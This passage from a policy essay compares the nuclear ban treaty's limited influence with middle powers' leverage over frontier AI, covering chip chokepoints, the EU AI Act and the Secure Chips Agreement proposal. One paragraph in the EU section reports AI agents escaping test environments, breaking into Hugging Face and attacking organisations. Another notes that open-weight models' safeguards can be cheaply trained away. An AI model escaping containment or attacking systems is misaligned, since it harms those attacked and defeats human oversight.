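The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The NPT's members had failed to agree on anything six months earlier, but consensus was much easier to reach in a meeting where no nuclear power or umbrella state had a vote.

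Members agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund, so they have no settled way to pay for the aid. In May, BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) had called victim assistance and clean-up a key test of the treaty's progress, and urged members to decide how to share the funding. It also warned that too much attention to procedure could delay the practical work, which is roughly what happened with funding.

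*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the declaration calls nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state" and promises dialogue with governments outside the treaty. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) lists the trends that alarmed the members: talk that normalises the spread of nuclear weapons, growing reliance on them in military policy, continued modernisation, and moves to deploy new types. By the members' own account, then, governments outside the treaty are moving away from its aims.

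Ban supporters have had more success in reviving research on the effects of nuclear war. In a statement to the conference, the international doctors' movement IPPNW (2026) welcomed a new UN scientific panel, which is carrying out the first comprehensive UN study of the subject in nearly four decades. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the ban treaty, proposed the panel. The World Health Organization is also updating an assessment more than thirty years old. New research could strengthen the humanitarian case, though governments that already accept that nuclear war would be catastrophic may still think deterrence is the best way to prevent it.

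### Public opinion in Japan, the United States and Europe

Stigma can influence an elected government only if it changes what voters think or how much they care. Surveys show broad support for the treaty in some countries, but they provide very little evidence about whether the treaty created that support.

The most detailed study comes from Japan. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people online in August 2019, with quotas for age, gender and prefecture. All of them read a short description of the treaty, and the researchers then divided them at random into five groups. One group of 260 went straight to the question of whether Japan should join. The others first read one of four messages against joining:

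- Security: the treaty might undermine American nuclear protection.
- Institutions: the treaty was weak and could not verify disarmament.
- Norms: the treaty might damage the NPT.
- Social pressure: 74 per cent of people who had answered like them opposed it. (The researchers invented this figure and told respondents so afterwards.)

In the group that read no message, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent did not and the rest were undecided. Support in the other four groups was between 72 and 75 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 260 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points, but probably not one of ten or more.

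Americans were much easier to persuade. In a parallel experiment with 1,219 people, support for joining the treaty fell by nearly 20 percentage points after respondents read the security or institutional argument. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) found that these official criticisms had little effect on people's opposition to nuclear arms. Many Americans would apparently like the weapons to disappear one day but do not want to give them up now, which is close to their government's stated position.

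Both experiments tested arguments against the treaty. They did not measure whether the treaty itself delegitimizes nuclear weapons, as campaigners hoped it would. Measuring that would require comparing the views of people who had heard of the treaty with those of similar people who had not. Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons goes back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so most of the 75 per cent probably had little to do with a treaty that was two years old.

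European poll results depend heavily on the question. ICAN's *New poll Europeans reject US nuclear weapons on own soil*, published a year after the treaty's adoption, covered countries that host American bombs. At least four times as many people favoured signing the treaty as opposed it, and at least twice as many wanted the bombs removed as wanted to keep them. But when researchers asked Dutch voters about joining without allies, a majority opposed it, although younger people, women and left-wing voters were more favourable. The Dutch result is the better guide to what voters would accept, because joining without allies is the choice a Dutch government would face.

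Russia's invasion of Ukraine then moved opinion the other way. *Hawks in the making?* reports on a survey of Europeans in September 2020 and again in June 2022. After the invasion, they viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably, were more willing to see nuclear weapons used, and supported withdrawing American ones significantly less. The same people answered both times, so the change cannot come from a different mix of respondents. The treaty entered into force between the two surveys, but any effect it had was too weak to offset the effect of the war.

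### Parliaments, cities and banks

Even strong public support has not persuaded the Japanese government to join the treaty. Baron and colleagues found that 72 per cent of people who identified with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party favoured joining. Yet when a survivors' group surveyed members of parliament in early 2026, none from that party replied, according to Jiji Press' *117 Lawmakers Say Japan Should Join Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2026). Only a fifth of all members responded, and the 117 who supported joining make up about a sixth of the parliament.

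The simplest explanation is that few Japanese choose a party because of its position on the treaty. If so, the ruling party risks little by ignoring a majority of its own supporters on this subject. Baron and colleagues had expected the gap between voters and government to force some kind of response. Kawasaki describes a debate about moving in the opposite direction, by relaxing Japan's long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country as the United States develops a new nuclear cruise missile.

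ICAN has also gathered pledges from legislators in the United States, France and Britain, and one of its campaigns won the support of 60 British parliamentarians. Hundreds of mayors have signed its Cities Appeal, including those of Berlin, Rome, Washington and New York. These campaigns keep the treaty in local politics and give activists something achievable to ask for. But mayors have no say over nuclear policy and take almost no political risk by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what a national government would do.

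By 2019 the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, had decided to sell its investments in companies that produce nuclear weapons. But ICAN found that banks, pension funds and other institutions had $748 billion invested in such companies between 2017 and 2019. That total overstates spending on the weapons themselves, because large arms companies also make airliners, satellites and conventional weapons. It also predates the treaty's entry into force, so it cannot show whether the ban has since reduced investment.

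Divestment is a weak way to stop nuclear weapons production. When a pension fund sells its shares, somebody else buys them, and the manufacturer still has its government contract. Enough sellers could make borrowing more expensive for a company, but a government that wants a new missile can pay more. Divestment is more useful to campaigners as a public judgement on the weapons, particularly when a large and cautious institution makes it.

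### Sweden, Switzerland and the pace of membership

Sweden and Switzerland should have been among the easiest countries to persuade to join the treaty. In 2017 neither belonged to a nuclear alliance, both had supported the humanitarian conferences, and both voted to adopt it. In 2021 ICAN's staff still thought Sweden might join soon.

In January 2019, a Swedish inquiry had already advised against joining the treaty. According to Williams, the inquiry concluded that unless members amended the text, joining would "without any doubt prevent a possible future Swedish membership of NATO". It also expected joining to stall Sweden's existing cooperation with the alliance. ICAN said the inquiry had misunderstood the treaty. Sweden applied to NATO in May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and joined in March 2024.

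The Swedish inquiry was right that Sweden had to choose between the ban treaty and nuclear protection, but "prevent" was too strong a word. A member can leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, and Sweden waited almost 22 months to enter NATO, so it would have had time to withdraw. Campaigners had expected the ban to make nuclear protection harder to justify, but the inquiry treated keeping that protection available as a reason not to join the treaty. With Sweden and Finland, which entered in April 2023, both in NATO, two more countries rely on American nuclear weapons now than when the treaty entered into force.

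Switzerland's parliament instructed the government to join the treaty, and opinion polls showed public support for joining. The government has repeatedly refused, citing the worsening security situation and its wish to concentrate on the NPT. This refusal is harder for campaigners to explain than Sweden's, because Switzerland has no ally to offend and joining has domestic support. Williams suggests that unanswered questions about verification may be one of many reasons countries stay out.

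Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, observed the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, as did Finland and Sweden before they joined the alliance. Germany said there that joining the treaty "would collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence". Kawasaki's newsletter also reported that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would attend the 2026 review conference as an observer. Sending an observer shows that a government does not want to dismiss the treaty altogether, but it creates no obligation.

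Membership has grown much more slowly since the early years. The treaty gained its first 50 parties in just over three years, or about 16 a year. The next 25 took six years, or about four a year. At least 47 of the 122 states that adopted the text in 2017 are still not parties, so the treaty could still grow among governments that already agree with it. Such members would strengthen the claim that most of the world rejects nuclear weapons, but their joining would not deprive any nuclear power of a base or an ally.

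### The nuclear powers

In its statement to the review conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing. But it also told the members that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". The admission is significant because the association favours disarmament and was speaking to a friendly audience.

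Supporters can point to some changes in how governments talk about nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group that includes six nuclear powers, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The members' statement may have helped, but Russia's threats over Ukraine also gave other governments an obvious reason to object. The G20 statement did not stop Russia, which had agreed to it, from relying more on nuclear threats. Two years later Russia published a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

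The nuclear-weapon states also appear to object less to the treaty's existence. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* notes that the fourth revision of the failed 2026 document still referred to the ban treaty. The reference probably survived the cuts to the draft because it commits nobody to anything.

France offers a more practical example. ICAN reported on 3 December 2026 that the National Assembly had voted to expand support for people affected by French nuclear tests in Algeria and French Polynesia. Such support is close to what Article 6 requires of treaty members. But France has had a compensation law for test victims since 2010, seven years before the treaty, so its own victims and legislators may have brought about the change without the treaty's influence.

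Some supporters hope that the ban will eventually bind every state through customary law. Williams cites the lawyers Mallory Stewart and Newell Highsmith, who argued in 2018 that this could happen only if states gave up nuclear weapons because they believed the law required it. The nuclear powers keep their arsenals and openly deny any such duty. If Stewart and Highsmith are right, customary law could hardly bring about disarmament, though it could confirm disarmament that had already happened. Kmentt thinks formal success matters less, because even a failed legal challenge might affect nuclear policy. Williams finds no evidence of such an effect and adds that an unfavourable court ruling could damage the ban.

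### The landmine and cluster munition bans

Campaigners' best evidence that a ban can influence outsiders comes from bans on other weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty to Enter Into Force*, Sanders-Zakre (2020) argued that earlier prohibitions had curbed the spread of weapons and strengthened norms against them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but in 2014 it restricted its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

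| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | 112 | 75 |
| Did states join while they still had the weapons? | Yes, including Britain, France and Germany | Yes, including Britain, France and Germany | No |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear powers |
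| States that gave notice of withdrawal in 2024 or 2025 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania | None |

The influence on outsiders was real but easy to reverse. President Trump lifted the American landmine restrictions in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022. But when Ukraine, an American partner, urgently needed weapons, the stigma did not stop Biden from sending it cluster munitions in 2023 and approving a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024.

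The withdrawals weaken the comparison more, because these countries had accepted the bans as law. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Between June and August that year, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five border Russia and decided they might need mines to stop an invasion. They are also democracies under NATO's nuclear umbrella, the kind of country that ban campaigners most want to persuade. Having given up the landmine ban because they feared invasion, they are very unlikely to renounce nuclear protection.

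The older bans have not collapsed. The Convention on Cluster Munitions still has 112 parties, according to its *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), a draft for a meeting in Laos that September. Most members of the landmine treaty have also stayed, although few of them face a threat like Russia.

A larger difference is that the earlier bans began with countries that owned the weapons. When Britain and Germany joined, they destroyed their stockpiles, so membership was a fair measure of a treaty's effect. Every member of the ban treaty was already free of nuclear weapons when it joined, including South Africa and Kazakhstan, which had once had them. Companies that make nuclear missiles for their own government also have no export market to lose, so they are less exposed than Textron, whose sales of cluster munitions depended heavily on foreign customers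 and export approval.

### Pressure on democracies and the wait for results

The campaign's record so far fits Williams's objection that stigma mainly affects democracies. Nearly all the mayors, legislators and pension funds ICAN has won over are in democratic countries, while China and North Korea have been expanding their arsenals and face no comparable campaign at home.

The treaty risks one-sided disarmament only if it gets democracies to give up nuclear weapons, and so far it has not. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, and no country hosting another's bombs has returned them because of the ban. It is therefore hard to argue that the treaty has already weakened Western deterrence. Critics have a stronger case when they say that pressure on democracies gives Moscow and Beijing no reason to negotiate. The political scientist Kjølv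 Egeland suggested in 2019 that this pressure might instead make democratic governments more willing to negotiate with their rivals. This is plausible, but no talks on nuclear cuts are under way.

Williams also accuses the treaty's supporters of treating all nuclear powers alike and so letting Russia escape blame for its threats. Their joint statement to the 2022 NPT conference avoided naming any country. But the chair of a humanitarian conference in Vienna that June wrote in a summary, which Williams quotes, that nuclear weapons embolden governments to start wars, and cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The members' caution is understandable, since they include Kazakhstan, which has a long border with Russia, but it makes the stigma less even-handed in practice than in the treaty's text.

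Supporters mainly answer the thin results by saying that norms take decades. Five years is a short time for any treaty, and the history of chemical weapons gives some support for patience. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 but did not agree to eliminate their stockpiles until 1993, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023.

Without a deadline, no amount of failure could count against the argument. ICAN's staff did set one in 2021, when they forecast that nuclear powers and other outsiders would begin adjusting their policies within a decade. Half of that time has passed, and most policy changes have gone in the other direction. The chemical precedent also depended on the states with the largest stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had, and Washington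 and Moscow took part in negotiating the 1993 ban.

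## What states without frontier AI can withhold

Some countries without frontier AI have leverage that most non-nuclear states lacked. A few make the machines, materials and chips that American AI companies depend on, and the European Union (EU) controls access to a large market for AI products. But the suppliers rely on the United States for protection, components and AI itself, and most other countries have nothing that a developer state badly needs.

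| Source of leverage | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | AI compared with nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to build | Eleven places seemed able to build a bomb within ten years in the mid-1960s | Very few can afford it, and they would need American chips | Weaker |
| Threat to leave or not renew a treaty | One renewal decision, in 1995, and a right to withdraw | No treaty limits frontier AI | Absent for now |
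| Control of a supply, territory or market | The uranium monopoly did not last; host countries can refuse bases | Chipmaking machines, materials, memory, chips and large markets | Stronger, for a few governments |
| Consent | Other states' acceptance supports five arsenals' legal standing | Companies need permission to sell | Weaker over governments, stronger over companies |
| Stigma | No visible effect on arsenals | Companies need customers, staff and investors | Probably stronger over companies, but untested |

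### Threatening to build frontier AI

A threat to build frontier AI is hard to believe because of the cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American companies will probably invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The EU hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven large AI computing centres. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, a strong result for its size, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. South Korea's models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

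A country that tried to build frontier AI anyway would probably need American permission. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and the US government could stop Nvidia from exporting them. In 1967 the superpowers negotiated for months over West Germany's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they could not be sure that anything else would stop it from getting nuclear weapons. A government that can block an AI project by refusing an export licence has little reason to make concessions in return for a promise not to start it.

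Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier are available at very low cost. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and nobody can recall a model after its release. A small country can therefore possess a fairly capable system without being able to build one, a situation with no nuclear equivalent.

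This means such a country could offer a different promise, to stop people on its territory from removing safeguards from powerful models or running them for dangerous purposes. If the developer states ever agreed on limits, they would want that promise from every country with large data centres. For now, open-weight models are more useful as insurance. A hospital system that can switch to a downloaded model has less to fear from an American decision to cut off access, although it still depends on a developer, usually Chinese, to publish the next version.

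### Leaving a treaty or refusing to join one

No treaty limits the capability of the AI systems a state may build, so governments cannot threaten to withdraw from one, but they can choose between rival groupings. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on secure AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both.

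Washington appears to care about these choices. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The wording is broad enough to cover independent projects among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is weak evidence of policy. Still, it suggests that a government's signature has some value in bargaining. Most obviously, the government could ask for chips and investment in return, since both groupings exist to promote cooperation on AI.

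### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on the most advanced chips. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, estimates that manufacturers use ASML equipment to make roughly 90 per cent of all semiconductors. ASML's largest customer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the leading AI processors. South Korean companies are leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies those processors with data quickly, and Japan provides specialised materials and production equipment.

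These positions are much stronger than the early uranium monopoly, because a competitor to ASML would have to reproduce a network of thousands of specialist suppliers. But withholding a lithography machine would take a long time to have an effect, because the machine would have made chips over the following years and existing data centres would keep running on the processors they already have. Refusing to supply memory or finished processors, or to service machines already in factories, would slow new construction sooner.

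Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to replace it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. The Centre for European Reform (2024) wrote that Washington had a similar fear: if it restricted European firms unilaterally, they would remove American technology from their products, so it needed European governments to cooperate.

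Nobody has tried to use these supplies to make a developer state restrain its AI companies. The essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that researchers have not tested how much leverage control of such supplies gives middle powers (influential states that cannot match the United States or China). The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, which restricted exports to China because the United States wanted it to.

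### Consent and stigma against companies

An AI company needs a foreign government's permission to sell its products in that country, and the government can attach conditions. Developer states can still train models without other countries' consent.

Companies may also be more sensitive to stigma than armies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Unlike a manufacturer of nuclear missiles, an AI company has to attract users, recruit scarce researchers and raise large sums from investors. Textron, which stopped making cluster munitions, is a closer precedent for AI companies than any nuclear contractor.

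However, hundreds of millions of people use AI and like it, so campaigners would have to stigmatize something narrower than AI itself. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, tried this in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it. Sceptics at the American Enterprise Institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

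Campaigners also have no equivalent of the survivors who spoke at the humanitarian conferences on nuclear weapons, because AI has not caused a comparable disaster. And public opinion would have much less influence on a company if its government decided the work was essential to national security and paid for it.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that affect both what other states can demand and what they can threaten. The main differences are:

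- Commercial value. A warhead earns nothing for the economy, so scrapping it involves little lost income. Limits on frontier AI could cost companies and their governments a great deal, which makes restraint a more expensive concession. The countries asking for it also want the products.
- No agreed threshold. The NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state by whether it had exploded a device. Klyman and Piliero argue that no single capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps to design medicines could also help to make a nerve agent. Without a threshold, it is hard to say what a developer state must stop doing, or whether it has stopped.
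- Harder monitoring. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium. A model is software that somebody can copy, and a data centre training a dangerous one may look the same as a data centre doing ordinary work.
- Speed. Several generations of AI systems can appear between two NPT Review Conferences, and many more in the time that stigma may need to work.
- No agreement between the developer states. Washington and Beijing have no joint plan for restraint that needs anyone else's signature.

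The last difference probably matters most for leverage. Mexico was able to add articles to the NPT because the superpowers already wanted a treaty. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a US–China agreement could plausibly be the basis for international limits, with each power bringing in its allies. It adds that this would be harder if development spread to more countries or if fewer states aligned with either power. A middle power that builds its own frontier AI would gain influence over an agreement but make one harder to reach.

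Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is the most thorough survey of such comparisons. It reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and sorts them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many of the works list the differences described above, and most of those that discuss an AI version of the IAEA stress that model's limits.

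Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. She identifies three functions that it serves:

- It supplies concepts. Researchers have adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether rival states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.
- It offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would reject an AI agreement with the same flaw.
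- It widens the range of policies that people take seriously. Governments did once discuss handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent.

Her point about warnings is convincing. If a nuclear policy worked because of a condition that AI lacks, a government that identifies the condition knows what it would have to create or do without. For instance, because software is hard to inspect, researchers have concentrated on chips, which are physical objects with few manufacturers. According to one of the works Hatz covers, checks on chips could make verification about as manageable as in past nuclear treaties. Another cautions that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that hardware controls cannot contain a model after someone has released its weights.

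Her evidence for the analogy's usefulness is weaker, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Authors who found the comparison unhelpful were less likely to have written such works. None of her four areas concerns how states without the bomb influenced those that had it. She comes closest in a criticism that some proposals would let a club of advanced states control the technology and leave other countries further behind.

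### The Netherlands, the European Union and Palau

The bargaining test used for the NPT weighs what a state loses by making a concession against the harm the concession would avert. The results differ greatly for a monopoly supplier, a large market and a small country that is neither.

| | Netherlands | European Union | Palau |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can withhold | Lithography machines, parts and servicing | Permission to sell AI models in its market | Its signature on agreements |
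| Harm to a developer state | Very large, but mostly delayed | Moderate, and mainly to companies | Negligible |
| Likelihood of acting | Very low if alone | High for fines, much lower for bans | High, since acting costs little |
| What it could realistically obtain | Exemptions for ASML | Safer testing and more disclosure | A hearing |

The Netherlands could do the most damage, but its leverage depends heavily on the United States, as Casteels (2026) shows in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. ASML makes almost all its sales in Asia and America, and less than 1 per cent in Europe. It develops and builds the light source for its machines in San Diego. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets the United States control goods made abroad if they rely on American technology. If the Dutch government stopped exports to America's chip suppliers, the United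 States could stop ASML from producing the machines at all.

Dutch governments have so far yielded to American pressure more often than they have applied their own. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, the Netherlands withdrew the licence to export EUV machines to China. In 2023 it restricted some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines too. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* says Washington brought its support for Ukraine into talks about the restrictions.

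The current dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). After that, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill in December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), but he was also preparing for the bill to pass.

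The Dutch response has mostly been lobbying. Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch MPs have now written to Congress while Prime Minister Rob Jetten seeks European support. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that the government would consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill became law. These efforts aim to protect ASML's sales and Dutch control over export policy. The Dutch government is unlikely to use its export licences to demand limits on American AI while it is struggling to keep control of them.

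A huge potential harm may still produce little leverage if it is unlikely. Suppose, on the scale used in the earlier illustration, that a Dutch cut-off would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, ten times the harm from an ordinary state leaving the NPT. If Washington thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a cut-off, removing the risk entirely is worth only 10 units, too little to justify a concession that would do 20 units of harm. Washington might be able to remove the risk with less harm to itself by threatening ASML.

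The Netherlands has more freedom to put pressure on China, but it has already withheld the EUV machines. It can still withhold sales of older machines and servicing of the hundreds already in China, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* It could in principle offer to continue both in return for safety commitments from Chinese AI developers, but the MATCH Act would remove its ability to keep supplying China if Beijing agreed.

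The EU has leverage that it can use with much less harm to itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

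A threat to fine these companies is believable because the Commission has a legal mandate to enforce the Act and Europe would lose little by doing so. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would risk a fine of at most $1.5 billion. Improving the isolation of its test systems would probably cost less and would let it keep its European customers. By the bargaining test, a target should make this kind of concession. A demand to stop training more capable models would cost far more to accept, and some companies might prefer to leave the European market.

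The investigations may also show how far a market regulator's power extends. The AI Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested this reading. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model when a company wants to sell it, but has little power over a dangerous system the company is still testing in California. It would have no power over one built only for the American armed forces. Developers that give their models away may also have few European sales to lose.

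Palau, a Pacific country with about 18,000 people, has no role in the chip supply chain and a tiny market. If it banned an American model, nearly all the harm would fall on its own citizens. Yet in 1995 the US government thought Palau's vote on extending the NPT was worth paying an air fare for. Nothing that the developer states want for AI depends on such a vote. Until something does, a country like Palau can speak at the United Nations or join a larger group, but its position is considerably weaker than in the nuclear case.

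### Retaliation and the price of access

Brookings expects the United States to react to even a modest attempt by middle powers to develop AI capacity together. The United States could attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its military alliances to discourage participation. Open pressure on American AI companies would presumably provoke a stronger response. For that reason, Brookings advises against using lithography machines and memory chips as weapons and prefers to present mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

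In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans. Europeans went without them for nearly three weeks. Washington can therefore cut off its allies at short notice, although the harm to American users may make it more reluctant to use such a broad measure again.

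One way to withstand retaliation is to share the losses. Export controls are a national responsibility in the EU, so the Dutch government alone takes the blame for decisions about ASML. Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, argues that deciding them at EU level would spread the losses from retaliation and leave other countries no single government to pressure. Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes a prepared list of countermeasures and a fund for affected companies. Both ideas would make a threat more credible, but the Netherlands would have to give up control of its most valuable export, and governments with little at stake in ASML would have to accept some of the losses.

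Even if middle powers united, they might not ask for restraint. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends that they supply chips, build data centres for American companies and back US foreign policy in exchange for guaranteed access to American frontier models. To make the demand credible, they would prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought suggests that they might also press the United States and China to slow down, but it treats a pause as a stopgap that Washington may well refuse. It also warns that middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead, which is a reason to make a deal early.

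Governments are tempted to ask for access because they can show voters and businesses the benefit at once, while the benefit of a slower AI race is uncertain and shared with every other country. A deal for access would also give American developers more customers and computing power, helping them build the next generation of systems sooner. The umbrella states made a similar choice in the 1960s. West Germany, for example, supported disarmament in principle while asking for a greater say in NATO's nuclear planning.

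Some campaigners want middle powers to use their economic weight to prevent the development of superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would use trade restrictions to deter any country, including a superpower, from developing it. Its members would have to fear superintelligence more than they fear losing American protection and technology. They would also have to trust one another not to accept a separate offer. Washington could most easily offer guaranteed access to the best American models.

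## Exchange treaties and ban treaties proposed for AI

Proposals for AI treaties follow both nuclear models. Under the exchange proposals, countries that regulate AI companies would receive advanced chips or access to AI models. Under the ban proposals, states would stop all development of superintelligence, and the United States and China would either lead the effort or face sanctions for staying out. No government has adopted any of these plans. Governments have put more effort into a narrower subject, weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, opposition from Russia and the United States kept governments from opening negotiations on binding rules for these weapons.

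### The Secure Chips Agreement

An exchange treaty needs something one side has and the other wants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes advanced AI chips. National governments would require companies to report very large training runs in advance, and might later require prior approval. An International AI Agency would check that these national rules met a common standard and would help members share the benefits of AI. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip its own identifier, and would later add random audits and security features built into the chips.

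Regulators would decide which training runs to examine by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Chips suit the plan because few companies can make them. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have at most three.

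A country that joined would have to oversee companies' training of large models, and in return could buy chips. The developer states would regulate their own companies too, and their regulators could refuse a training run that looked too dangerous. But the developer states would not accept a ceiling on what AI can do. Belfield expects the threshold for oversight to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems.

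The timing of this exchange is fairer than in the NPT, whose non-nuclear members gave up the bomb at once and then waited for the nuclear states to disarm. Buyers need new chips every few years, so suppliers have to keep delivering. If the suppliers stop, a buyer can stop enforcing the rules and keep using the chips it has.

The penalty for cheating is less fair, because it would barely affect the United States. If the agency decided that American rules were too weak, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying American companies. All three rely on American protection and would probably refuse. Other members would therefore have great difficulty enforcing the treaty against Washington, which could enforce it against almost everyone else. The nuclear-weapon states have a similar advantage under Article VI because they can veto action against themselves in the Security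 Council.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership. He thinks a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. Allies would gain some influence over how the partnership trained its models. Countries outside the partnership would face a small group of states that alone could build frontier AI, much as the NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the partnership's last phase.

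The plan assumes developers will keep needing huge numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms let them manage with fewer, or if they learned to spread training across many small sites.

### Chips for Peace

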